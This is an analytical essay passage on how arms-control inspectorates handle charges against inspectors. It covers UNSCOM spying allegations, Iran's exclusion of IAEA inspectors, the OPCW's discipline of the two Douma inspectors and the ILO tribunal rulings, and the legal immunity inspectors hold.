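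The US government did confirm that month that it had run an eavesdropping operation with UNSCOM, code-named Shake the Tree. The operation used commercial scanners to pick up Iraqi officials' radio messages directing the hiding of weapons. UNSCOM's leaders knew about it, and its stated purpose fell within their mandate.

On 2 March Gellman (1999) described a second operation that was much harder to defend. UNSCOM had cameras at Iraqi weapons plants and laboratories, and at first its inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. From March 1996, with Iraq's consent, the cameras sent their pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations that American technicians built and maintained. According to Gellman's unnamed sources, these technicians were intelligence operatives who hid antennas in the stations to intercept microwave links between Iraqi commanders and their troops. The intercepted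 messages were useful to American military planners but mostly had nothing to do with banned weapons.

The sources said Washington had deliberately kept this from Butler and his Swedish predecessor, Rolf Ekeus. They also said the CIA had told Charles Duelfer, the American deputy to both men, so that UNSCOM's headquarters would not interfere. Duelfer did not return Gellman's calls. American officials had considered the risk of discrediting international arms control and decided that Iraq mattered enough, and discovery was unlikely enough, to go ahead.

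Ekeus did not believe the story. He pointed out that the relay stations stood in the open under Iraqi control, and that Iraqi counterintelligence agents were always taking them apart and would have noticed anything odd. Butler's spokesman said he had no knowledge of the matter, but close associates told Gellman that Butler had said privately that he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers" if it was true. James Rubin of the State Department would neither confirm nor deny it. He argued that UNSCOM was no precedent for other inspections, because other countries accept inspectors voluntarily. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, White House spokesman David Leavy acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but said all of it was meant to support UNSCOM.

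The second operation probably did take place. Gellman cited documents as well as officials, and when he asked for comment, four parts of the US government declined to repeat their earlier categorical denials. But no one with authority over UNSCOM's staff seems to have made a public finding about it or against a named inspector. Annan had no authority over UNSCOM's operations. The Security Council did, but the United States, a permanent member, could have vetoed an inquiry. The Washington Post agreed to the government's request to withhold the names of the three technicians it had identified.

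Even if Gellman's sources were right, the 1997 expulsion did little to stop the spying. Nobody has shown that any of the six Americans took part in it. The antennas were in the relay stations, and the nine staff who stayed in Baghdad kept the camera screens running. The eavesdropping began in the mid-1990s and lasted three years, so it may well have continued throughout the week when no American inspectors were in Iraq.

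Gellman also reported that Colonel James Moore, an American air force officer who directed UNSCOM's operations, had clashed repeatedly with the engineer in charge of the relay stations, who told UNSCOM very little about his work. The US government eventually recalled Moore. Gellman did not say the clashes were the reason, but a government can recall an officer it has lent if he asks awkward questions.

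### What changed for UNMOVIC

Later that March, a UN panel on Iraqi disarmament recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments, and using monitoring only to carry out Security Council resolutions (Springer, *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*). Fourteen of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, so these proposals came largely from insiders.

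In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its inspectors were UN employees paid from Iraqi oil revenue, and the UN Charter forbade them to take instructions from any government. Its head was Hans Blix, a Swede who had previously led the IAEA. He welcomed tips from intelligence services but insisted that UNMOVIC give them no information in return. He also put a single officer in charge of contacts with the services.

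These changes addressed the problem of loyalty fairly well. UNMOVIC's inspectors no longer depended on a defence ministry for their salary and next job, so they had less reason to please one. But a UN contract does not prevent someone from secretly working for a government, and UNMOVIC still needed American equipment, including a U-2 spy plane to take photographs. In January 2003 Saddam Hussein accused its inspectors of intelligence work, though nothing comparable to the reports of 1999 seems to have come out about them. The reform was tested only briefly, since UNMOVIC inspected Iraq for less than four months before leaving in March 2003, just ahead of the American-led invasion.

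### The inspector at Natanz

Iran's treatment of one IAEA inspector in 2019 is unusual because Iran accused her of something specific. When she arrived at the Natanz enrichment plant on 28 October, a detector at the entrance set off an alarm. Iran said the detector had reacted to traces of explosive nitrates. It refused her entry, cancelled her accreditation and briefly kept her from leaving the country.

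Iran's ambassador to the agency, Kazem Gharibabadi, gave his government's version in Vienna on 7 November. He said that the alarm had sounded repeatedly, that the inspector had slipped away to a bathroom while waiting for a fuller search, and that the alarm did not sound when she came back. He added that Iranian officials then found traces in the bathroom and on her handbag.

The IAEA replied that, based on the information it had, it disagreed with Iran's account. It said that the inspector had been carrying out official duties and that preventing her from leaving was unacceptable. An inspector's protection from arrest is separate from her access to a site, and Iran had a far better claim to refuse her access than to prevent her from leaving.

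Any nuclear plant would reasonably keep someone out after an explosives alarm. But the alarm alone proves very little, because detectors give false alarms and can react to nitrates from fertiliser or some medicines. In this case there was physical evidence, which a laboratory acceptable to both sides could have tested. No such test seems to have been made public, so the inspector lost her access without being cleared or convicted.

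### Iran and the IAEA since June 2025

On 31 May 2025 the IAEA issued a critical report on Iran, and on 12 June its Board of Governors declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States later joined. Iran accused the agency of paving the way for the attacks. TRT World reported that Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, stood by the report and denied that it had given anyone diplomatic cover.

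Iran's parliament responded on 25 June with a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA until conditions were met, including the safety of nuclear sites. Three days later the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, announced that Iran would ban Grossi from the country and would not let the agency install cameras at Iranian nuclear sites, as TRT World's *Iran bars UN nuclear chief, halts surveillance at nuclear sites* reported.

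The last inspectors left on 4 July, after spending the war in Tehran unable to visit any nuclear site. The agency withdrew them because it feared for their safety, according to people familiar with the matter cited in the Hindustan Times' *UN pulls nuclear inspectors out of Iran for safety reasons*. The article also mentions death threats against Grossi from lawmakers and media close to the government. A newsletter, Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, claims instead that Iran asked the inspectors to leave. The agency's version is better supported, but the difference may be small. An organisation will usually withdraw its inspectors without waiting for an expulsion order when a country bars them from the sites and its politicians threaten their chief.

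Access was still very limited when a second war began on 28 February 2026, again with American and Israeli strikes. The agency withdrew its inspectors once more. In September, Grossi told its General Conference that it had carried out no inspections in Iran for over six months, apart from one visit to the Bushehr power station in June. The Tehran Times' *Grossi's toxic legacy* quotes this statement but otherwise attacks him. Inspectors visited Bushehr again in September, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026).

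The Board also reported Iran to the Security Council in September. Iran was by then keeping out the IAEA's most senior official, and its own nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, missed the General Conference because Austria refused him a visa. According to ETV Bharat's *Iran Denounces Austria For Blocking Its Nuclear Chief From A Meeting* (2026), Austria said it had no choice because a UN travel ban applied to Eslami and a Security Council committee had rejected its request for an exemption.

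In November Grossi proposed a gradual return, starting with technical talks, but Iran declined, saying the security situation made it impossible (Süddeutsche Zeitung). On 15 November Gharibabadi, by then a deputy foreign minister, ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war was definitively over and Iran's conditions had been met. He suspected that the agency wanted to inspect them to find out how well American weapons had worked (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA*, 2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran at the Board of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*, 2026). On 29 November Eslami said that the agency could not demand inspections of sites under threat or attack while it refused to condemn the strikes on them (The Times of Israel, *Iran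 says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). Iran's position was the same at the start of December.

Iran has a serious argument about safety. The agency has twice withdrawn its inspectors because of the fighting, and it recognises that attacks on nuclear sites have created unprecedented difficulties. But safety does not explain why Iran wants the agency to condemn someone first, or why Iran has not supplied the information Grossi wants about its undamaged sites, which it could send without admitting inspectors. Iran's stronger reply is that this information might help someone choose the next targets. There is no public proof for Iran's charge that the agency passes secrets to Iran's enemies, but after UNSCOM the fear is not absurd.

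### Charges against a person and charges against an agency

Of these cases, only the 2019 accusation was about a specific act by an ordinary inspector. Iraq objected to Americans as a group in 1997 and to the mix of nationalities on one team in 1998. Iran's 2025 law applies to the whole agency and contains no accusation of misconduct against any inspector, yet it has kept out far more inspectors than any accusation against an individual.

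Iran has accused Grossi by name of acting under pressure and of passing sensitive information about its facilities to the United States and Israel, which would be grave misconduct if true. But most of its complaints concern what the agency published or failed to condemn, and he is a target largely because he leads it. His legal status in Iran is unclear. The Swiss news agency AWP reported in 2026 that Iran had declared him persona non grata, and an Iranian lawmaker called him an "undesirable person" that November, according to Trend's *Iranian MP says allowing IAEA chief into country would threaten security*. Iran does not seem to have published a formal order, and the 1959 agreement would not allow it to expel him for his official reports.

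An organisation can replace a person accused of misconduct while it investigates the charge, but it can't do much about a complaint against the organisation itself. Iran, for example, would still keep inspectors out of Natanz if Grossi replaced all of them now.

### Who bears the cost

Expelled inspectors fly home and usually keep their jobs. The six Americans whom Iraq expelled in 1997 were away for about a week, but the other parties could not see what Iraq was doing during that time. Iraq had already been blocking inspections for nearly two weeks when Butler said, two days before the expulsion, that it had moved two fermenters, which can grow bacteria for weapons. The United Nations (1997) reported that, by Iraq's own figures, the fermenters could have produced a significant quantity of biological weapons within a week. Butler said only that his inspectors could no longer check whether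 Iraq was doing this.

The gap after December 1998, when Iraq kept inspectors out for almost four years, did far more damage, most of all to Iraq. Governments that no longer had inspectors there relied on defectors, satellite pictures and old suspicions, and the United States and Britain went to war in 2003 over weapons that Iraq did not have. The American search led by Duelfer, the former deputy head of UNSCOM, reported in 2004 that there were no stockpiles.

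In Iran, the IAEA has been unable to inspect any of the seven sites attacked in June 2025, according to The New Arab's *UN unable to inspect Iran nuclear sites after US-Israeli attacks*. The agency does not know what has happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which could be enough for up to ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further. It also does not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025 and which inspectors were due to visit the next day. This does not prove that Iran has diverted anything, but a longer gap in inspections will make it harder for Iran to prove that it has not.

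The loss also affects some countries more than others. American, Israeli and European intelligence services watch Iran closely and still have some idea of what is happening there. Most IAEA members have no such services and depend on the agency's reports, so they must now either do without information or trust governments that have taken sides in the war.

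## Investigation and discipline by the inspector's own organisation

A host government can exclude an inspector, but only his employer can reprimand, demote or dismiss him. If the employer is an international organisation, it may have to defend its decision before the ILO Administrative Tribunal. The OPCW, for example, found that two inspectors who had worked on its investigation of the alleged chemical attack at Douma had committed serious breaches of confidentiality. It punished both men, and one of them appealed successfully.

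### The OPCW's procedure

OPCW officials sign individual secrecy agreements. According to the OPCW report on the Douma case, these forbid them to use or pass on confidential information from their work unless the Director-General specifically authorises it. The ban continues after they leave. The OPCW confidentiality annex makes the Director-General responsible for enforcing the agreements. Besides investigating, he must punish staff who are found to have violated their obligations, but the annex lets him decide how severely.

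Under the OPCW's confidentiality policy (OPCW, 2019), the Director-General must immediately tell the staff and states involved in writing when he decides to investigate. Once there is a prima facie case, he can suspend a suspect or cut off his access to files, and can also stop his pay. The suspect should receive a registered letter that gives the grounds and explains how to challenge the decision. Stopping pay is a heavy measure at this stage, because the investigation may take months and may clear the suspect.

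The Director-General produces two versions of the final report. The full version goes to the people directly involved, including any state that complained and the accused, who can therefore read the case against them. Other member states can ask for a version without the confidential material. The policy also requires objectivity and due process, but it does not mention a hearing or a right to question witnesses.

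For serving staff, the policy leaves the choice of penalty to the OPCW's staff rules and requires the Director-General to weigh the severity of the breach and the person's responsibility for it. For former staff, it lists three penalties: a written censure, a bar on working for the OPCW again, and the loss of financial or other entitlements, such as those from the OPCW's provident fund. The Director-General can impose any of these without asking the Joint Disciplinary Committee, an internal advisory body, for its recommendation, so former staff have less protection than serving staff. The drafters may have thought a simpler procedure was enough because the OPCW can't dismiss former staff, but a censure for leaking secrets could still keep a scientist from being hired elsewhere.

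An employee who disputes a penalty normally goes first to the OPCW's internal Appeals Council and then to the Administrative Tribunal in Geneva. The employee can skip the Appeals Council if the Director-General agrees. This staff rule appears in the tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232*, a case about the dismissal of a Director-General.

The IAEA's founding documents cover discipline in less detail than the OPCW's. The IAEA Statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information that they learn at work. The Model Additional Protocol requires the agency to have a procedure, approved by the Board of Governors, for handling alleged breaches of confidentiality. Neither text requires the Director General to investigate whenever a state complains. In 2007, when an Iranian diplomat accused Chris Charlier of passing on nuclear secrets, the IAEA could treat the charge as part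 of a political quarrel. At the OPCW, a written allegation from a member state would have forced an investigation, which might have cleared him. IAEA staff can appeal to the same tribunal as OPCW staff.

### The two inspectors and the Douma investigation

On 7 April 2018 dozens of people died in Douma, a town near Damascus that rebels then held. The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government and bombed Syria a week later. The OPCW sent a fact-finding mission to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons, but the mission had no mandate to say who had used them. Much of the later argument concerned two gas cylinders, one on a bed beneath a hole in the roof and the other on a balcony. If they had fallen from the air, the government was the obvious suspect, because the rebels had no aircraft, but if somebody had carried them in, the rebels might have staged the attack.

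The OPCW's report on the leak calls the two accused men Inspector A and Inspector B. They were Ian Henderson and Brendan Whelan, according to *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them*, an article very critical of both. Both men joined the OPCW in its early years, rose to team leader, left, and later returned at a lower grade.

Whelan, a chemist, was a member of the mission but never left its command post in Damascus, because he had not completed the training for fieldwork. He helped draft the interim report. Consortium News' *OPCW Execs Praised Whistleblower & Criticized Syria Cover-up, Leaks Reveal* (2020), an account sympathetic to him, reports that on 22 June 2018 he emailed the Director-General's chief of cabinet, Robert Fairweather, to protest that an altered version of his draft misrepresented the facts. The OPCW says he later confirmed in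 writing that he agreed with the interim report it released. His contract expired at the end of August.

Henderson was stationed at the command post and helped the mission with samples and measurements, including measurements of the cylinders. According to the OPCW report, in July 2018 he approached companies without authorisation about an engineering study of the cylinders, and the mission's leader told him to stop contacting outsiders. In August he recruited professors at a university anyway and led them to believe that the OPCW was officially engaging them. More than a month later he obtained written permission from a senior official who did not know about the leader's instruction. He told this official that the professors would see only open-source material.

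In its final report, published on 1 March 2019, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon. Henderson had argued in a paper dated two days earlier that the cylinders had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from the air. The paper appeared on about 13 May on the website of the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, which disputed the official account of the attack. Two days later the OPCW suspended Henderson and had him escorted out of its headquarters, according to the *Deniers* article. His contract was about to end and the formal investigation did not begin until about two months later, so the OPCW may have relied on its general staff rules rather than the interim measures in the confidentiality policy.

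### What the investigators found

The Director-General, Fernando Arias, opened the investigation in July 2019 and put his deputy in charge. Two outside investigators assisted, the deputy told member states (OPCW, 2020). They interviewed 29 people, examined emails and other records, and finished in February 2020. Neither accused man cooperated, although the OPCW considered it their duty to do so. The OPCW offered to pay for each man to come to The Hague, read the draft report and comment on it. Henderson did not reply, and Whelan set conditions that the OPCW considered incompatible with its procedures.

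Syria later questioned whether the policy allowed outside investigators, and asked what would stop them from leaking information themselves. In a reply attached to the *Note Verbal* (2020) from the Permanent Mission of the Syrian Arab Republic to the OPCW, the OPCW said that the investigators had signed secrecy agreements, received security training and worked on encrypted laptops, and that the OPCW had kept all the evidence. It did not cite a specific rule that allowed it to hire them. The policy provides only that the Director-General may designate a senior staff member to investigate, which the deputy clearly was. Bringing in outsiders to help him seems sensible, since the accused men's complaint was about the organisation's own managers.

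The professors' testimony, a USB drive and Henderson's own admission made a strong case against him. He said the drive, which he had given to the professors, held only open-source information. The investigators had it forensically examined and found documents and images that the OPCW had classified as Highly Protected, its top category. He and the professors had also exchanged drafts through his personal Gmail account. He had shown his paper to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it, and he admitted distributing it but would not say to whom.

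The report is much vaguer about Whelan. It found that after he left in August 2018 he kept approaching staff, some of whom had no need to know, to discuss Highly Protected information about Douma. It doesn't say how many people he approached or what he told them. The other evidence against him was circumstantial. He knew about Henderson's paper, which Henderson finished months after Whelan left, and a month before the leak he referred a staff member to an article on the website that later published the paper. The report also describes his letter to Arias challenging the final report, and his attempt in August 2019 to recruit former colleagues to what it calls his campaign.

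The investigators could not establish who had sent the paper to the website. Henderson had told officials that he was surprised to see it there but happy that it was public. At least seven other people had seen the paper, and any of them could have passed it on. The investigators noted that both men had refused to give evidence, but did not treat their silence as proof. In April 2020 Syria asked whether this meant that the leaker still worked at the OPCW, and the OPCW's reply did not answer the question.

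The report then called the breaches deliberate, premeditated and serious, but its reasoning is rather weak. It said that Henderson's paper had been misused to attack the OPCW's competence and credibility. That damage came mostly from the paper's publication, which the investigators had not been able to attribute to either man. Henderson can fairly be criticised for spreading copies until a leak became likely. The argument is much weaker against Whelan, who did not write the paper and had not been shown to have distributed it.

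The OPCW and Syria also disagreed about Henderson's role. The OPCW said he had never belonged to the mission and had given it only minor support. Syria produced the record of a notification from 27 April 2018, in which the OPCW had added his name to the list of people who would visit a warehouse in Douma.

A United Nations (2020) document that records Henderson's statement at a meeting of Security Council members also describes him as a member of the team that had deployed. The dispute over whether he was on the team hardly matters for discipline, because the secrecy agreement bound him either way. It matters more to his supporters' argument that the OPCW played down his role to discredit him.

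### The penalties

The published investigation report promises more staff training and a review of the OPCW's rules, but it does not say what would happen to the two men. The *Deniers* article says that the OPCW censured both in 2020. Whelan writes that Arias also barred him for life from returning to the OPCW. The policy allows both penalties for former staff, so his account is plausible, but he is the only source for the lifetime bar. Neither account mentions any loss of provident fund money.

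Whelan also says that Arias punished him for supposedly contributing to the leak of Henderson's paper. The ground given in the investigation report, however, is that he had discussed classified information with staff who had no need to know it. The investigators found too little evidence that he sent the paper to the website, so if the sanction letter did blame him for the leak, it went further than they had.

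These penalties were mild for such a serious accusation. The report described premeditated breaches involving the most sensitive category of information, but a censure and a bar on re-employment do little to a man who has already left, beyond damaging his reputation. An employer can penalise a current inspector much more heavily, which gives it a reason to act before his contract ends.

### The tribunal's ruling for Whelan

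Whelan appealed, and the tribunal ruled in his favour in about November 2025. Hardly anyone noticed until 30 April 2026, when the journalist Aaron Mate published an article by Whelan about the case. Whelan says that the tribunal ordered the OPCW to reverse the sanction and pay damages. The *Deniers* article, written by a fierce critic of Whelan, also reports that he won. It says that the judges accepted his argument that the OPCW had not followed due process and awarded him 20,000 euros in moral damages, which compensate for distress and injury to reputation. He had initially asked for 350,000.

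Neither account explains exactly which step the OPCW got wrong. The OPCW had offered Whelan a chance to comment on the draft report, but this evidently did not satisfy the judges.

The critic stresses that the case was about the OPCW's disciplinary procedure, not what happened in Douma. The ruling set aside Whelan's punishment because the procedure was faulty. It does not show that he kept the secrets he had promised to keep, who leaked Henderson's paper, or whether rebels staged the attack. Some of Whelan's supporters nevertheless celebrated it as a vindication of everything he had said.

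Whelan's own argument is more careful. He acknowledges that the case was about his sanction, but says the OPCW's submissions confirmed his main complaints. One submission was an email in which the chief of cabinet passed on an instruction from Arias to "not engage with this person". Whelan says the OPCW told him the same day that he was a suspect. The email is good evidence that the leadership did not want to talk to him, but weaker evidence of a cover-up, because an organisation might also refuse to discuss classified work with a former employee who keeps contacting its staff. It is also a submission by one party rather than a finding by the court.

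### How much proof the tribunal requires

The confidentiality policy defines how much evidence the Director-General needs to open an investigation and how much makes a prima facie case, but not how much he needs to punish someone. Under the tribunal's case law, the organisation must prove misconduct beyond a reasonable doubt, the standard that criminal courts use in many countries.

Union Syndicale's *EPO*, a staff union's summary of three judgments against the European Patent Office, describes one case in which the office's disciplinary committee recommended punishing an employee named Hardon without requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt. The tribunal set the punishment aside, awarded her 20,000 euros in moral damages and sent the matter to a new committee to reconsider under that standard. It did not reinstate her or decide that she was innocent, so an employee can win at the tribunal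 and still face the same charge again.

In another of the three cases, the office had punished an employee for forwarding a letter to the staff union, and the tribunal held that a letter does not become confidential merely because the sender says so. An OPCW inspector would find this defence harder to use, since the OPCW has formal classification categories. If a host reveals sensitive information during an inspection without classifying it, the inspectors must treat it as Highly Protected until the host says otherwise.

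Other tribunals require less proof. The United Nations Appeals Tribunal (UNAT), for example, requires "clear and convincing evidence", which means that the facts must be highly probable. UNAT (2026) applied this test in the case of Yaser Abu Zeid, whom the UN agency for Palestinian refugees had dismissed for misconduct without a termination payment. An inspectorate within the United Nations could therefore punish its staff on somewhat weaker evidence than the OPCW or the IAEA.

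The stricter standard protects innocent inspectors, but it makes spies hard to punish, because the employer can hardly prove the charge if a security service withholds its evidence. The employer can still keep the inspector away from sensitive files and let his contract expire, but it can't safely dismiss him for spying.

### The dismissal of José Bustani

The tribunal's most important decision about the OPCW concerned its first Director-General, José Bustani of Brazil. In May 2000 member states reappointed him by acclamation for a second four-year term from May 2001. In March 2002 the United States, one of the OPCW's main funders, asked the Executive Council to call for his resignation, accusing him of poor financial management and of destroying staff morale, among other things. The motion fell short of the required two-thirds majority, with 17 votes in favour, five against and 18 abstentions.

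The United States then obtained a special session of the Conference of the States Parties, in which every member state has a vote. On 22 April the Conference dismissed Bustani with immediate effect by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions. In its decision, the Conference said only that a lack of confidence in him had jeopardised the OPCW's effective functioning.

Bustani complained to the Administrative Tribunal. The OPCW argued that the tribunal had no authority over the case, because a Director-General is not an ordinary staff member and a vote by member states is a political act. The tribunal rejected both arguments in its 2003 judgment. It held that the Director-General is an international civil servant like the rest of the staff, and that ending his appointment early is an administrative decision even if the motives are political. Otherwise, states could have avoided the tribunal's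 review by voting on a dismissal themselves.

The judges then held that the dismissal was unlawful. They called the independence of international civil servants an essential guarantee for both the staff and their organisations, and reasoned that officials would be vulnerable to political pressure if the Conference could end an appointment whenever it liked. They did not rule out removing a Director-General for grave misconduct, but he would first have to be able to defend himself effectively before an independent and impartial body. Bustani had answered the American criticisms, but he had not been given such a procedure.

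The judgment also helps inspectors. If a state dislikes an inspector's conclusions and presses the secretariat to dismiss him, the secretariat can reply that the tribunal would overturn a dismissal made without proof or a fair procedure. The inspected state can still delist the inspector, but would find it harder to end his career.

The protection came too late to save Bustani's job. He had not asked for it back, and the OPCW had already found a successor. The tribunal awarded him the pay he would have received up to May 2005, less any payments he had received on leaving, plus 50,000 euros in moral damages and 5,000 in costs. He had claimed a million euros in moral damages and promised to give it to the OPCW's aid programme for developing countries. A government determined to remove an official might consider the award a reasonable price, especially as all the member states share the bill.

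### Leak or whistleblowing

Arias told member states in February 2020 that the two inspectors "are not whistle-blowers". Diplomat Magazine's *OPCW's Director-General Shares Report Findings with States Parties* reproduces part of the statement, in which he described them as people who could not accept that the evidence did not support their views, and who broke the rules when they persuaded nobody. He added that both had incomplete information. Most of the analysis took place after Henderson had stopped helping the mission and Whelan had left.

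The two men's supporters believe that managers hid inconvenient evidence and then punished the scientists who objected. The Courage Foundation, a campaign group with close links to WikiLeaks, complains that the investigation failed to find the leaker and condemned two critics instead. In its questions to the OPCW, Syria raised another of Henderson's allegations, that only one person who had gone to Douma, a paramedic, was on the core team that wrote the final report. The OPCW did not address this in its reply, which said that the investigation was meant to decide whether staff had broken confidentiality, not to assess the information they had disclosed.

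The supporters' best evidence concerns a June 2018 consultation with German military toxicologists. Mate, who has campaigned for Whelan, writes in *‘Highly Protected’* that the toxicologists said the way the victims had died did not fit chlorine poisoning, and that the final report left this out. Whelan raised the omission in letters to Arias in March and April 2019. Mate quotes a submission in which the OPCW accused Whelan of including classified information from toxicology experts in those letters and acknowledged that the final report did not contain that information.

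If Mate describes the charge correctly, it is hard to defend. The Director-General is entitled to see the organisation's secrets, and a complaint to him about missing evidence is useless unless it describes that evidence. The OPCW may have objected to the way Whelan sent the letters, or to his keeping such detailed information after he left. Even so, punishing someone for writing to the head of the organisation would encourage future critics to go to journalists instead.

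The omission does not prove that the final report was wrong. Experts disagree, and the *Deniers* article says the report dealt with most of the allegedly suppressed material in Whelan's draft. Whelan's letters accused the investigation of bias in its use of evidence, but he says they did not dispute whether a chemical attack had taken place.

In October 2019 he did go outside the organisation. Under the name "Alex", he presented emails, text messages and draft reports to an invited panel in Brussels, and WikiLeaks began publishing documents the following month. This looks like a much bigger breach than talking to former colleagues, but the investigation report of February 2020 does not mention it. The *Deniers* article also accuses him of exaggeration. He reportedly claimed that his original draft had called Douma a "non chemical-related event", when the draft had listed this only as one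 possibility and had not ruled out a chemical attack.

In 2018 Henderson misled the professors and a senior official while the investigation was still under way, months before there was a final report to expose, so whistleblowing is a poor description of what he did. The word better describes Whelan's email of June 2018 and his letters to Arias, in which he took a specific scientific complaint to people who could deal with it. He also tried several times to meet Arias. According to Whelan, the only substantive answer was a letter in June 2019 that addressed none of his points and reminded him of his secrecy agreement.

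Under the confidentiality policy, good intentions can make an unauthorised disclosure less serious but do not excuse it. Even if the OPCW is right about the breach, it may have treated Whelan's complaint badly. Arias was the person who could have dealt with the complaint, and he also decided Whelan's punishment. He reduced this conflict of interest by choosing outside investigators, but he kept the final decision.

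Whistleblowers can't count on the tribunal either. In GlobaLeaks' *Public Statement on ILOAT Judgement in the case of Dr Franscesco Zambon* (2025), six organisations that support whistleblowers or campaign against corruption said they were deeply concerned and disappointed by the tribunal's ruling in Francesco Zambon's case against the World Health Organization (WHO). Zambon had protested when the WHO withdrew a report on Italy's response to the coronavirus. Whelan won on procedure, which is a safer ground for an appeal than arguing that one was right to speak out.

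### What happened to the Douma reports

The OPCW never withdrew its final report on Douma. Its confidentiality policy provides for punishing people and tightening security, but it has no procedure for checking an inspector's earlier work once he is accused of misconduct. The lack of one did little harm in the Douma case, because the two men had not written the final report and were attacking it. Whelan was the main author of the interim report, but the final report had already replaced it.

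An inspector who took bribes to hide a violation would be a harder problem, because dismissing him would not correct the reports he had signed. Other states might go on relying on those reports for years. The OPCW would have to decide for itself which inspections to repeat and which samples to analyse again, and a site might have changed since the original inspection.

The OPCW gave Henderson's paper a second reading by telling him to pass it to its new Investigation and Identification Team, because the question of how the cylinders had arrived bore on who was responsible. Unlike the fact-finding mission, this team was allowed to name the perpetrators. Arab News reported that Russia and its allies threatened to block the OPCW's budget if it included money for the team. In 2023 the team blamed at least one Syrian air force helicopter for the attack. It found that the gas had killed 43 people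 it could name, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*. Its conclusion contradicts Henderson's theory that someone had put the cylinders there by hand. The team belonged to the organisation Henderson had accused, so his supporters were unlikely to accept its findings.

According to the *Deniers* article, the tribunal appears to have called for the withdrawal of the OPCW's report on the two inspectors because the disciplinary procedure was flawed. When the article came out in 2026, about six months after the ruling, the report was still on the OPCW's website, including its finding that Inspector B had committed a serious breach.

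## Immunity from prosecution and how it is waived

An inspector's employer can end her career, but only a court can fine or imprison her. In most cases, the inspected state's courts cannot try her for what she did on a mission unless her employer waives her immunity.

The inspected state controls the police and courts where the inspector works. Without immunity, it could let a factory owner sue her for what she wrote in a report, or arrest her over a minor car accident on the morning of an inspection. Even without a conviction, a few days in a cell would disrupt the visit and worry her colleagues.

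Immunity exists to protect the inspectors' work. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors receive it "for the sake of this Convention" and not for their personal benefit, according to the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. An inspector therefore cannot waive her own immunity, even to clear her name in court, and her employer can waive it without her consent.

### Functional immunity

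Functional immunity, the narrower of the two kinds, covers only official acts. The UN convention on privileges and immunities (United Nations, 1946) makes UN officials immune from legal process for what they say, write or do "in their official capacity". The IAEA's *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1959) applies the same rule to the agency's staff. A company cannot sue an IAEA official over a sentence in a report, but a landlord can sue him over unpaid rent, and the police can charge him with drunk driving while off duty.

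Immunity for official acts alone would not be enough for inspectors, because the police could arrest one first and argue later about whether the act was official. Both agreements therefore give more protection to people on missions. The UN convention gives it to "experts", who carry out missions for the UN without being on its staff. Many of the specialists whom governments lent to UNSCOM, the UN commission that inspected Iraq in the 1990s, were probably experts in this sense. The IAEA extends similar protection to its own staff while they work as inspectors and travel to and from inspections.

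During that time nobody may arrest or detain them or seize their personal baggage. The authorities may not search or take their papers, and they may communicate with headquarters in code or by courier. But they are immune from legal process only for official acts. If an IAEA inspector injures a pedestrian while driving to dinner, the police cannot arrest him during the mission, but a prosecutor can open a case and the pedestrian can sue.

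IAEA inspectors have this extra protection only "so far as is necessary" for their work, which gives an inspected state some room to dispute whether it applies. In 2019, for example, Iran could have argued, though weakly, that the inspector it had turned away from Natanz had no work left to do and so had no protection from detention. The protection expressly covers travel to and from the job. Iran had a better case for searching her handbag. An inspector's baggage has the same protection as that of a diplomat of comparable rank, and the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations lets officials open a diplomat's baggage, in the diplomat's presence, if they have serious grounds to think it contains something illegal. Repeated explosives alarms would probably count as serious grounds.

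The 1959 agreement protects all the agency's property from search and confiscation, whoever is holding it. It has no separate rule on samples or instruments, but this protection should cover a swab or a camera that belongs to the agency. The Director General, Rafael Grossi, and his deputies have full diplomatic immunity, which is more protection than inspectors have.

States can opt out of parts of the agreement when they accept it. The list of reservations to the IAEA's *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2025) includes one from Burkina Faso, which denies the privileges on its territory to its own citizens who serve as IAEA officials, experts or mission participants. The agreement would therefore not stop Burkina Faso's courts from trying a Burkinabe inspector at home, even for something written in a report.

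### Diplomatic-type immunity

Arms control treaties often give inspectors wider protection, modelled on that of diplomats. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear test-ban treaty both do this. The test-ban treaty's protocol appears as a schedule, not yet in force, to the Government of Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998). The United States and the Soviet Union did the same for their own inspectors in START, the 1991 treaty that cut their long-range nuclear weapons. The START rules are in the US State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*.

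All three treaties borrow articles from the Vienna Convention, which the US government explains in its article-by-article analysis of the test-ban treaty, available online from the Federation of American Scientists. Article 29 forbids any arrest or detention of an inspector and obliges the host to protect the inspector from attack. Article 31 gives inspectors complete immunity from the host's criminal courts. It also gives them immunity from civil and administrative courts, with a few exceptions such as disputes over privately owned land or an inheritance. Another exception covers private business, but the treaties forbid inspectors to do any business in the inspected state. Under the same article, inspectors need not testify as witnesses.

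An OPCW inspector who injures a pedestrian on the way to dinner is much better protected than an IAEA inspector who does the same. While the OPCW inspector is in the country on the mission, nobody there can prosecute or sue her, even though she was off duty.

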